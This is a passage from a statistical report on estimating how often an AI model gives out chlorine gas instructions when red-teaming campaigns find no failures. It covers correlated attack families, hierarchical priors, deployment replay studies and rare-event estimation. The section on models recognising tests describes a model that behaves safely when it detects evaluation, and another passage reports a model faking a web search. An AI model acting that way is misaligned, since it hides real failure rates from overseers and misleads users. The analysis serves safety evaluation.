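Families can also produce the same predictions as doubt about the rate, which is a less obvious problem. Suppose the campaign's 500 probes will come from 20 families of 25, and a colleague of the expert also gives a clean run a 70% chance and expects one failure on average. Unlike the expert, the colleague is certain of the long-run failure rate, having seen hundreds of attack families tried on this model. About 1.9% of families work, and within a working family, 10.6% of variants succeed. The overall rate is 0.019 × 0.106, or about 0.002.

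The chance of a clean run takes three steps:

1. A family that works still has a 0.894^25, or 6%, chance of producing 25 clean probes.
2. A new family therefore produces at least one failure with probability 0.019 × 0.94, or 1.8%.
3. All 20 families are clean with probability 0.9822^20, or 70%.

The statistician hears the same two answers as before and fits the same prior, Beta(0.2, 100). The campaign finds no failures, and his estimate of the failure rate falls sixfold, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 3,000. The colleague's estimate doesn't change. The colleague already knew that 1.9% of families work and that 20 families would probably all miss, so seeing them miss adds no information about the long-run rate. Over the next million probes from new families, the colleague expects about 2,000 failures, but the statistician's updated prior, which is supposed to represent the colleague's belief, implies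 333.

Under Beta(0.2, 100), every pair of the 500 probes has a correlation of 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), or about 0.01. The colleague thinks the correlation is about 0.1 within a family and zero between families. Either belief spreads the predicted count enough to give a 70% chance of a clean run.

Asking for the full distribution of counts might seem to solve this. It does separate the colleague from the beta prior, but not from the zero-lump prior, with its 69% weight on a rate of exactly zero:

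| Failures in 500 probes | Beta prior, independent probes | Zero-lump prior, independent probes | Known rate, 20 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 7% |
| 3 | 4% | 7% | 7% |
| 4 or more | 9% | 12% | 12% |

The last two columns differ by less than one percentage point at every count from zero to four, which is far too small a difference to detect in an expert's answers. Yet someone with the zero-lump prior would lower their estimate from 1 in 500 to 1 in 8,800 after a clean run.

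The match arises because, under the colleague's beliefs, there is a 68% chance that none of the 20 families in this campaign works, and in that case any number of further variants from those families would also be clean. The colleague is therefore unsure about the rate for this particular batch of families. A clean run is good evidence that the batch is harmless, but the statistician mistakenly treats the batch's rate as the model's.

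### Overrating a clean run

Even if a developer's prior doesn't depend on predicted counts, the update can still be wrong. The factor (1 − *p*)^*n* is the probability of a clean run at failure rate *p* if the *n* probes are independent. When probes come in families, this factor is too small. Bay and Yearick prove that whenever success rates vary between groups, a group is more likely to have no successes than the average rate alone implies. In their work a success is a correct answer, but the same proof applies to attacks.

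If the failure rate is known to be 0.002, the chance of a clean run is 37% assuming independence and 70% using the colleague's figures. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the model never fails and that it fails at a rate of 0.002. After a clean run, the developer should give the 0.002 rate a 41% chance using the colleague's figures, compared with 27% assuming independence.

The upper bound rises further when probes are not independent. For 500 independent clean probes, the 95% bound is 0.6%. Suppose instead that the 500 clean probes come from 20 families and the share of families that work is unknown. If 10.6% of variants succeed in any family that works, the bound is 1.6%. If every variant in a working family succeeds, the bound is 14%, because the 500 probes amount to only 20 independent attempts.

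It would be convenient to correct for this by putting the effective sample size into the old formula. With 147 probes in place of 500, the chance of a clean run at a rate of 0.002 becomes 74%. But Kaur warns that the design effect describes the variance of the count, so this substitution is only a rough approximation. The chance of zero failures also depends on how the family rates are distributed. All four rows below have 20 families of 25 and an average rate of 0.002, and the last three have an intraclass correlation of about 0.1:

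| How families differ | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|
| They don't, so probes are independent | 37% |
| Kuk's q-power distribution | 45% |
| Family rates follow a beta distribution | 61% |
| 1.9% of families work and the rest never do | 70% |

The second row comes from toxicology, where the "families" are litters of laboratory animals. Elmore reports Kuk's objection that the beta-binomial tends to underestimate the chance that a litter has at least one affected animal, and so makes clean litters look too common. Kuk proposed the q-power distribution to fix this. In Elmore's own simulations, at rates of 10% or more, the beta-binomial gave better estimates of the average rate and the correlation. A red team could therefore know both *p* and *r* exactly and still be unsure whether a clean run had a 45% or a 70% chance.

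The developer controls how many variants each family gets. With the colleague's figures, the chance that 500 probes find nothing is 91% with 5 families of 100 probes, 70% with 20 families of 25, 44% with 100 families of 5, and 37% with 500 families of one. New attack ideas are harder to find than variants of old ones, which is presumably why campaigns contain so many variants.

### How strong the dependence is in practice

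Nobody seems to have measured the intraclass correlation for attack families when failures are as rare as 1 in 500. The available figures, from more common failures or other kinds of test, range from about 0.01 to 0.9.

The evidence closest to red teaming concerns repeated attempts at the same harmful request. Feng and colleagues fitted beta distributions to success rates across requests, often with parameters *a* below 1 and *b* below 2. The correlation between two attempts at one request is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so it was above 0.25 in those cases. With a correlation that high, any number of attempts at a single request tells a developer less about the average rate than four independent attempts would.

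In tests of refusals, too, repeating a prompt often gives the same result. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature (how random the sampling is) and random seed. An automated judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. The rest, about three quarters, received the same label all 20 times. For one model at temperature zero, at least 9 of the 81 prompts with changing labels changed only because the judge was inconsistent.

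Larsen's results don't mean that repeated samples of one prompt influence each other. Bay and Yearick used published logs of language models solving mathematics problems to separate two sources of correlation. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6, while drift in a problem's success rate from one session to the next produced a correlation of about 0.0007. If the same holds for refusals, repeated samples of one prompt are close to independent given that prompt's own refusal rate, but they provide very little information about other prompts.

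Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, samples the same safety prompts many times and treats every answer as an independent trial. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if outputs are correlated, for example through shared model state or the way a service handles requests. The approximation is probably good for a single prompt, but when estimating a rate across many prompts, the differences between prompts are likely to be a much bigger problem than anything in the serving system.

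Different prompts can also be near-copies. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and found clusters in all 15 benchmarks and subsets they examined, including three parts of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. On four sets of attacks from the security tool Garak, counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

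*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance advice, is an extreme case from outside AI safety. It has about 45 question variants for each underlying rule. The average correlation between variants of the same rule was 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of 127 to 133 questions. Accounting for this correlation widened the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so three leading models with close scores could no longer be told apart.

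Instructions to red teamers create a weaker dependence across much larger groups. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, had one language model write attacks under 45 sets of instructions, based on five real templates, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. About 17% succeeded. Their statistical model gives a variance of 0.021 for the template and 0.046 for the type of harm, both in log-odds. At a 17% success rate, this implies a correlation of only about 0.01 between attacks that share a template and a type of harm. But each set of instructions produced 100 attacks per target, and in a group that large, a correlation of 0.01 halves the effective number of attacks. The true correlation may be higher, because the statistical model attributes some differences between templates to features such as worked examples. Attacks succeeded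 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't.

Two studies that found high correlations measured graders rather than attacks, so their figures can't be used as the correlation within an attack family. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge each answer in a set ten times. On the main test set, the correlation between repeated judgements was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine different judge models were worth about two independent ones. These results do show that asking the same judge again is a poor way to catch a missed failure. A judge that keeps missing one kind of failure is a shared source of error across probes, and can make a whole campaign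 look clean.

### Questions that separate the two beliefs

Because the measured correlations vary so widely, the developer also has to ask the experts about dependence. Two additional questions are enough to separate the beliefs in the example. The first is how many families would break in a campaign that finds any failures, and how many failures each broken family would contain. The second is how likely it is that, if the first campaign was clean, another with 20 completely new families would be clean too.

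| | Beta prior, independent probes | Zero-lump prior, independent probes | Known rate, 20 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families broken, if any | 2.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Failures per broken family | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Second campaign clean, new families | 89% | 98% | 70% |
| Second campaign clean, same families | 89% | 98% | 98% |

If the expert doubts the rate, a clean first campaign raises her estimate of the chance of a clean second one from 70% to 89%. The colleague learns nothing about new families from the first campaign, so the colleague's estimate stays at 70%. The number of failures per broken family also distinguishes the colleague's view from the zero-lump prior, which the distribution of counts couldn't do.

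The last row shows why the question has to include the words "new families". If the second campaign uses new variants of the old attacks, the colleague also becomes very confident, because 25 clean probes are good evidence that a particular family doesn't work. A developer who left them out could get an answer of 98% from someone whose estimate of the model's failure rate hadn't changed.

The developer can check the first answer against past campaigns if someone recorded each probe's family. The answer to the second-campaign question is harder to check because doing so requires pairs of campaigns on the same model with no shared attacks.

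### Hierarchical models

Most experts will have both kinds of uncertainty. A *hierarchical model* can represent both by giving each family its own failure rate and treating those rates as draws from a shared distribution whose mean is the long-run rate. The expert's answers then have to determine both the mean and the spread of that distribution.

A simple version treats each family as a unit. Let *q* be the chance that a new family is broken, meaning that it produces at least one failure in 25 probes, and give *q* a beta prior. Suppose the expert gives the first campaign of twenty families a 70% chance of being clean and, if it is, gives a second campaign an 80% chance. The probability that all twenty families are clean is then 0.70, and the probability that all forty are clean is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The beta prior that fits both is about Beta(0.61, 25.2), which implies an average of 0.47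 broken families per campaign. To match her average of one failure per campaign, each broken family must produce about 2.1 failures on average.

After a clean run the prior becomes Beta(0.61, 45.2), and the mean of *q* falls from 2.4% to 1.3%. If the number of failures per broken family stays the same, the failure rate falls in proportion, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 890. Here is the same calculation for other answers:

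| Chance that the second campaign is clean | Failures per broken family | Mean rate after one clean campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8 | 1 in 500 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1 in 630 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 1 in 890 |
| 85% | 1.6 | 1 in 1,500 |

The middle column helps check whether an expert's answers are consistent. In this model, an answer of 85% is inconsistent with expecting three failures in each broken family. The final column is less encouraging, because moving from 80% to 85% changes the estimate by a factor of 1.7.

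A developer might prefer to learn the spread from data. The best evidence that hierarchical models are worth the trouble comes from Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), whose paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommended the uniform prior for small test sets. They simulated tests in which questions come in groups. The overall success rate θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and each group's rate follows

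θₜ ~ Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ)).

A large *d* means the groups are alike, and the correlation within a group is 1/(*d* + 1). The number of successes in each group is beta-binomial. The simulations drew *d* from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and measured how often various intervals, at 95% and other confidence levels, contained the true θ.

Methods that ignored the groups gave intervals that were too narrow, as did a standard correction for clustered data when the test was small. Only the hierarchical Bayesian model had the right coverage at every sample size, partly because the simulated data came from the same model and priors that the method assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues generated data from other priors, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

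The model's default priors don't suit rare failures. For 20 families of 25 probes with no failures, the model gives a mean failure rate of about 2.4%, with 95% of the weight below about 8%. The uniform prior with independent probes gives 0.2% and 0.6%. The estimates differ because a *d* of 1 means a correlation of 0.5, and a run with no failures can't show whether failures cluster less than that. The answer therefore depends on the prior for *d* even more than the earlier examples depended on the prior for *p*.

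Finding the families automatically doesn't avoid this. Llewellyn and colleagues' model, which infers clusters from the prompts' wording, reduced prediction errors by 4% to 73% on the four Garak attack sets. But it assumes that every prompt in a cluster has the same success rate, and it gives each cluster its own uniform prior. On the set with the lowest success rate, about 4%, treating every prompt as its own cluster raised the estimate to 7%, because the prior pulled each cluster's estimate towards 50%. With 20 clean families of 25 probes each, the same kind of prior gives a mean rate of 1/27, or 3.7%.

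Noisy judging adds another unknown. Zhang and Martinez's model estimates a judge's error rates and the correlation between its repeated ratings without human labels. Four ratings per item are not always enough to determine the model's parameters, but five are enough in almost every case. When nearly all the true labels are "no failure", the estimates from a campaign of ordinary size will be poor even with five ratings per item.

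The most promising way to estimate the correlation is probably to use earlier campaigns on similar models, or on more common harms, where enough families produced failures to count them in each family. A developer would then have to argue that chlorine gas attacks cluster in the same way, or else report the worst conclusion under any correlation consistent with the evidence.

Hierarchical models also only deal with families. In adaptive red teaming, each campaign counts as one observation, however many probes it contains. A developer could get a second observation by running another campaign with a new team and no shared notes. But both teams would attack the same model, and if it detects that every campaign is a test, a second clean result would add almost no evidence to the first.

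## From failures under red teaming to failures in deployment

After 500 clean chlorine gas probes, the expert's prior gives a mean probe failure rate of 1 in 3,000. But the developer wants to know how often the model will give usable instructions to real users, most of whom never ask for them. According to the fourth premise, someone can state and defend a relation between these two rates.

### Why a clean run doesn't carry over

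Kaur shows that a red-teaming campaign that finds no failures does not, by itself, put an upper limit on how often a model fails in deployment. Suppose a model fails on every input in some set A and on no others, and that red teamers almost never send inputs from A but nearly all real users do. The campaign will probably find no failures, even though the model will fail in nearly every real use.

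For example, the model might give out the recipe in any conversation longer than 50 messages. If only one probe in 100,000 is that long, 500 probes have a 99.5% chance of all passing, whatever share of real conversations are that long. Nobody believes anything so extreme about chlorine gas, but ruling it out takes a linking assumption in addition to the 500 results.

Kaur also measured how closely test prompts resemble ordinary use by comparing two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the user queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

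These figures describe only ordinary traffic. People who want to make chlorine gas may well write prompts like those in AdvBench, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question. A developer also can't tell from similar wording how many times higher or lower the failure rate will be in deployment, which is the number needed for the prior.

### Replaying real conversations

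One way to avoid the problem is to test the new model on inputs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI did this. The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge then checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure, including hateful content and lying about the use of tools. The share of replies that failed was the forecast of the failure rate in deployment.

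The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Its main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21.

The first forecasts therefore came before GPT-5.4's release and the final ones after it, but both came before anyone had seen how the model behaved in deployment.

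For comparison, the researchers used Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and the closest thing in the study to red-team probes. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the deployed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of the 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

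Of the six misses by the adversarial prompts, three concerned extremist content. All four models had a measured failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the results showed no change between models. In real use, the rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. The lower figure is probably based on only a couple of cases, but the higher one is based on about thirty.

The study's primary hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a simple forecast that every failure rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The hypothesis failed. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be.

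The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

To find the cause, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, so that only the testing environment differed from real use. Most of the large errors remained. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect copy of the environment. Changes in what users asked therefore mattered less than differences in the software around the model, which engineers can fix. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which summarizes the work, reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts.

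People outside the company can't replay its private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. For five OpenAI models, 95% of their predictions were within a factor of 11 of the deployed rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for failures involving tools and long tasks, which are largely absent from WildChat.

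These are good results for a linking assumption, but they link one set of ordinary conversations to another. A developer with this data hardly needs a red-team prior for common failures, but most of the replayed conversations would never mention chlorine gas.

### From adversarial prompts to real use

The study's appendix contains the nearest thing to a measured link between red-team results and deployment. For each kind of disallowed content, the researchers fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

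ln(deployed rate) = α × ln(failure rate on adversarial prompts) + β.

They estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's results on the adversarial prompts to predict its deployed rate. Three points are very few for a line with two unknowns. The predictions below are per 100,000 replies:

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.4 failures on adversarial prompts | Deployed rate | Predicted by the line | Predicted by simulation |
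|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Other sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
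| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Seven of the nine predictions from the line were within a factor of about two. The other two were 16 times and more than 30 times too low. They were for the only two categories with a failure rate of 0.0% on the adversarial prompts, and a developer most needs an accurate prediction when red teaming finds no failures.

Part of the reason is that the researchers added half a failure to every count, because zero has no logarithm. When a run has no failures, the prediction depends on that added half and on the number of prompts. For extremism, the three earlier models had no failures either, which left almost nothing to fit a line to.

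The ratio between the two rates varies widely in the same data. Dividing each deployed rate by the matching adversarial rate gives values from about 1 in 1,300 (self-harm, GPT-5.1) to about 1 in 44 (sexual content, GPT-5.2), excluding the clean runs. For hate, the ratio rose from about 1 in 1,000 with GPT-5 to 1 in 120 with GPT-5.2. A developer who measured the ratio on one model and applied it to a later one could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost nine.

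### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves better under test than in use, its failure rate on probes falls without any change in its failure rate in deployment. To measure how easily GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use, OpenAI's researchers showed it complete records of its own earlier work and asked which of the two each record came from. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions seemed to explain most of its answers.

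Suppose a model refuses whenever it recognises a test and otherwise fails at some fixed rate on a given request. If it recognises 98.9% of probes and mistakes 5.4% of real uses for tests, it fails about 85 times as often in real use as in the red-team campaign. If it instead recognises 99.99% of probes, the figure for a set of scheming tests, the ratio is about 9,500. If it recognises every probe, the campaign will find no failures, whatever the failure rate in real use.

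That calculation is a worst case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. If suspecting a test made it refuse only in those cases, the correction would be a factor of about 1.4. The correction could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to several thousand, and a developer has little evidence for choosing a value.

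Developers sometimes calibrate an attack method on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur points out that this will make the method look more powerful than it is if the real target behaves differently once it infers it is being evaluated.

Models mostly don't recognize replayed conversations as tests, but agent sessions are harder to replay because agents' tools read and change files and websites. For internal coding sessions, the researchers had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When that model also had the original session, the code, and records of past tool calls, a judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without that information, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

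### From hundreds of queries to millions

Deployment is also larger than a red-teaming campaign. To account for this, Jones and colleagues estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer contains the harmful content. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will nearly always pass a single test, but it is more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

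Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*),

and estimates *c* and *k* from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. This form follows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, under fairly general conditions.

Suppose the one-in-100 query elicits the chlorine gas recipe with probability 1 in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query with probability 1 in 10,000. Then −ln *Q* has dropped by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it drops by a third with each further tenfold increase, the one-in-10,000 query has a probability of 0.2%, the one-in-100,000 query 1.7%, and the one-in-a-million query 6.5%. None of the first 1,000 queries would have looked dangerous after a single try.

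Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any answer naming the key ingredient, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

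The method could replace some of what the expert supplies. Her answers couldn't determine how much weight the prior should put on very low rates, but elicitation probabilities are evidence about such rates even when every probe passes. However, Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployed queries come from the same distribution, and they mention adaptive attackers as a case where that assumption would fail. Their forecasts extend a red-teaming campaign to more probes of the same kind but don't link those probes to ordinary use.

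### Measuring the failure probability of one prompt

Three methods from 2026 estimate how often a model produces a rare output in response to one fixed prompt. They aim to use far fewer samples than counting failures would require.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights until the failure becomes common. It then uses importance sampling, which means sampling from the altered model and weighting each failing output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. If half the altered model's outputs fail, and each failing output is a million times less likely under the original, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 2 million.

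They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The models were small, and most of the events were simple, such as a particular word fragment appearing in the output. The method also needs a signal that guides the weights towards the failure, which is easier to define for a word than for usable instructions.

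*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) presents a method that works when safety training has made a failure rarer. ALE compares the output probabilities of the models before and after that training, then shifts them in the opposite direction until failures are common enough to count. From one batch of about 1,000 labelled outputs, it estimates how quickly the failure rate falls as the shift is undone, and extrapolates to the safety-trained model.

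Of 41 estimates for versions of an eight-billion-parameter model, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The worst estimate was about one-eighth of the measured rate. Reweighting the same outputs by importance sampling sometimes produced much larger errors, because the altered model rarely wrote the kind of failure that the safer model still produced. All these tests involved short pieces of insecure code.

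*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare failures without changing the model. The method starts many answers at once, pauses at intervals, copies the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure, and drops some of the others. Each answer carries a weight that corrects for the copying, so the estimate is right on average. For a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 81,000, the best version was roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling, and one version was less efficient than plain sampling. The samples remain usable if the developer later widens the definition of failure, which is an advantage for red teaming.

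| Method | What it estimates | Inputs | Rarest cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Failure probability of the worst queries | A sample from one distribution | Worst of about 100,000 queries |
| Iterative unalignment | Probability of a rare output | One fixed prompt | 1 in a billion |
| ALE | Failure rate before and after safety training | Fixed prompts | A few in 100,000 |
| Weighted ensemble | Probability of a rare output | One fixed prompt | About 1 in 100,000 |

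For a single chlorine gas prompt, a good estimate from any of these methods would be better than an expert's guess. But the probe failure rate is an average over many prompts, and a few unusual ones can account for most of it. Suppose a developer measures 500 prompts and finds a failure probability of 1 in 10 million for each. If one prompt in 10,000 works half the time, the true average is about 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times higher, and the developer's sample has a 95% chance of containing no such prompt.

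Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, do average over inputs. They estimate how often a given word fragment is a small model's most likely next one, at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Someone still has to specify the input distribution, and the accuracy of an estimate for deployment depends on how well that distribution matches real use.

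### Putting the link into the prior

A simple way to include a linking assumption is to write

deployed failure rate = probe failure rate × *F*,

where *F* is an uncertain factor with a prior of its own. For chlorine gas, *F* depends on how many real uses ask for the recipe and how skilful those requests are compared with the red team's. It also has to correct for any difference in the model's behaviour under test.

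Suppose the developer's best guess for *F* is 1 in 10,000. That would be right if one use in 10,000 were a request like the probes and such requests failed equally often. To represent doubt about *F*, the developer gives it a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, independent of the probe failure rate. "Tenfold" in the table means that the developer is 95% sure the true factor lies between a tenth of the best guess and ten times it. All the deployed rates are those after 500 clean probes:

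| Doubt about *F* | Mean, expert's prior | 95% upper limit, expert's prior | Mean, uniform prior | 95% upper limit, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 5.8 million | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Tenfold | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 630,000 |
| Hundredfold | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
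| Thousandfold | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 240,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Using the expert's prior instead of the uniform one lowers the mean sixfold in every row. Uncertainty about *F* raises it twofold, 16-fold and 500-fold in the three rows. The two effects are equal when *F* is uncertain by a factor of about 40. Beyond that point, the developer's uncertainty about real use affects the mean more than the expert's prior does. In the last row the mean is higher than the 95% limit, because a small chance of a very large *F* dominates the average.

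The expert's prior still matters for some decisions. With tenfold doubt, her prior supports the developer's claim of a 95% chance that fewer than one in a million uses will fail, but the uniform prior does not. With hundredfold doubt, her prior only just supports the claim, and with thousandfold doubt, neither prior does.

OpenAI's line-fitting errors give a rough idea of how much doubt is reasonable. If the nine errors were drawn from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its 95% range would be about 25-fold either way. But two errors account for nearly all of that width, and both came from clean runs. OpenAI could also count these failures in ordinary traffic and calibrate on earlier models. For chlorine gas, a developer would struggle to defend a range narrower than fortyfold.

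Another 5,000 clean probes would lower the expert's mean probe failure rate from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 28,000, but they would provide no information about *F*. They also wouldn't reduce the error from a wrong best guess for *F*. If *F* is really centred on 1 in 1,000, every rate in the table is ten times too low.

Multiplication also implies that a model that never fails on probes never fails in use, which Kaur's example contradicts. A better formula adds a separate rate for failures on inputs unlike any probe. If that rate were 1 in 2 million, it would be 15 times the mean in the table's first row, and no number of probes without a failure would reduce it.

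To narrow the range for *F*, a developer needs to observe failures both in testing and in deployment. OpenAI's study covered about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds of misaligned behaviour to find. Their detection threshold for a new kind was 1 in 35,000 conversations (0.00286%). At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and fewer than ten would be very unlikely.

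A failure with a rate just below that threshold could happen more than 28,000 times a day at a billion uses a day. The chlorine gas target of one in a million is 29 times lower than the threshold, and the tolerable rate for a catastrophic failure would be lower still. OpenAI accepts that the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends red teaming for those. A developer can therefore measure *F* for hateful content or invented facts, but for chlorine gas it has to assume a similar factor or ask the experts to estimate *F* too, with no outcomes to check their answers against.

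## Drawing cautious conclusions from partial beliefs

A developer who publishes a failure rate for chlorine gas requests may have to defend it to a regulator. The expert's prior, Beta(0.2, 100), matches both of her statements, but it also assigns 17% probability to rates below one in a million, which she never mentioned.

### What makes a prior defensible

A defensible prior has to match the expert's stated beliefs. It should also add no unstated assumption that determines the result, and a doubter should be able to challenge it with evidence. Beta(0.2, 100) matches the stated beliefs. For claims about very low rates, however, its result depends on an unstated assumption, because a prior that puts a lump of probability on a rate of exactly zero and a prior that puts it on tiny nonzero rates both fit the expert's answers but lead to opposite conclusions.

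Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make the same complaint about complete priors in general. An assessor who has to state a whole distribution will probably include assumptions they can't justify, and those assumptions can decide the result when testing finds no failures.

The third standard is hard to meet for any judgement about a hidden rate. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that people judge probabilities well when they make frequent predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software has seen few products and has too little information to know the true failure rates of the best ones, and red teamers are in much the same position.

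In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) go further and doubt that assessors have a complete distribution in mind. If assessors don't, fitting a curve to a few of their answers attributes beliefs to them that they don't hold.

### Working with every prior that fits

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, such as "I am 60% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000". Instead of choosing one prior, the statistician considers every prior that agrees with those statements, updates each one with the test results, and reports the most pessimistic answer. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011, and researchers have since applied it to nuclear protection software and self-driving cars.

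Suppose an assessor holds only that 60% belief about chlorine gas probes. The worst-case confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 then stays at 60%, however many independent probes produce no failures.

For example, the prior could put 60% of its weight at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 40% at 1 in 9,999. A clean run of 30,000 probes has about a 4.98% chance at either rate, so seeing one leaves the confidence at about 60%. For a longer run, the statistician can move the two rates closer together. A clean run can't lower the confidence below 60%, because it is at least as likely at every rate at or below 1 in 10,000 as at any higher rate.

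The same belief is more useful for a weaker claim. If the developer only wants to show that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the worst prior has 60% at 1 in 10,000 and 40% just above 1 in 1,000. Testing can distinguish rates this far apart, and about 2,820 clean probes raise confidence in the claim to 95%. The belief gives no support for a stricter claim, such as 1 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues also found that, for self-driving cars, no amount of testing supports a claim stricter than the one in the assessor's stated belief.

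The result also depends on which quantity the developer reports. Before testing, the worst-case *mean* failure rate is about 40%, because the assessor hasn't ruled out a model that always fails. It falls to about 1 in 2,000 after 500 clean probes and about 1 in 9,400 after 30,000. So the 60% belief is informative about the mean even though testing never changes the confidence.

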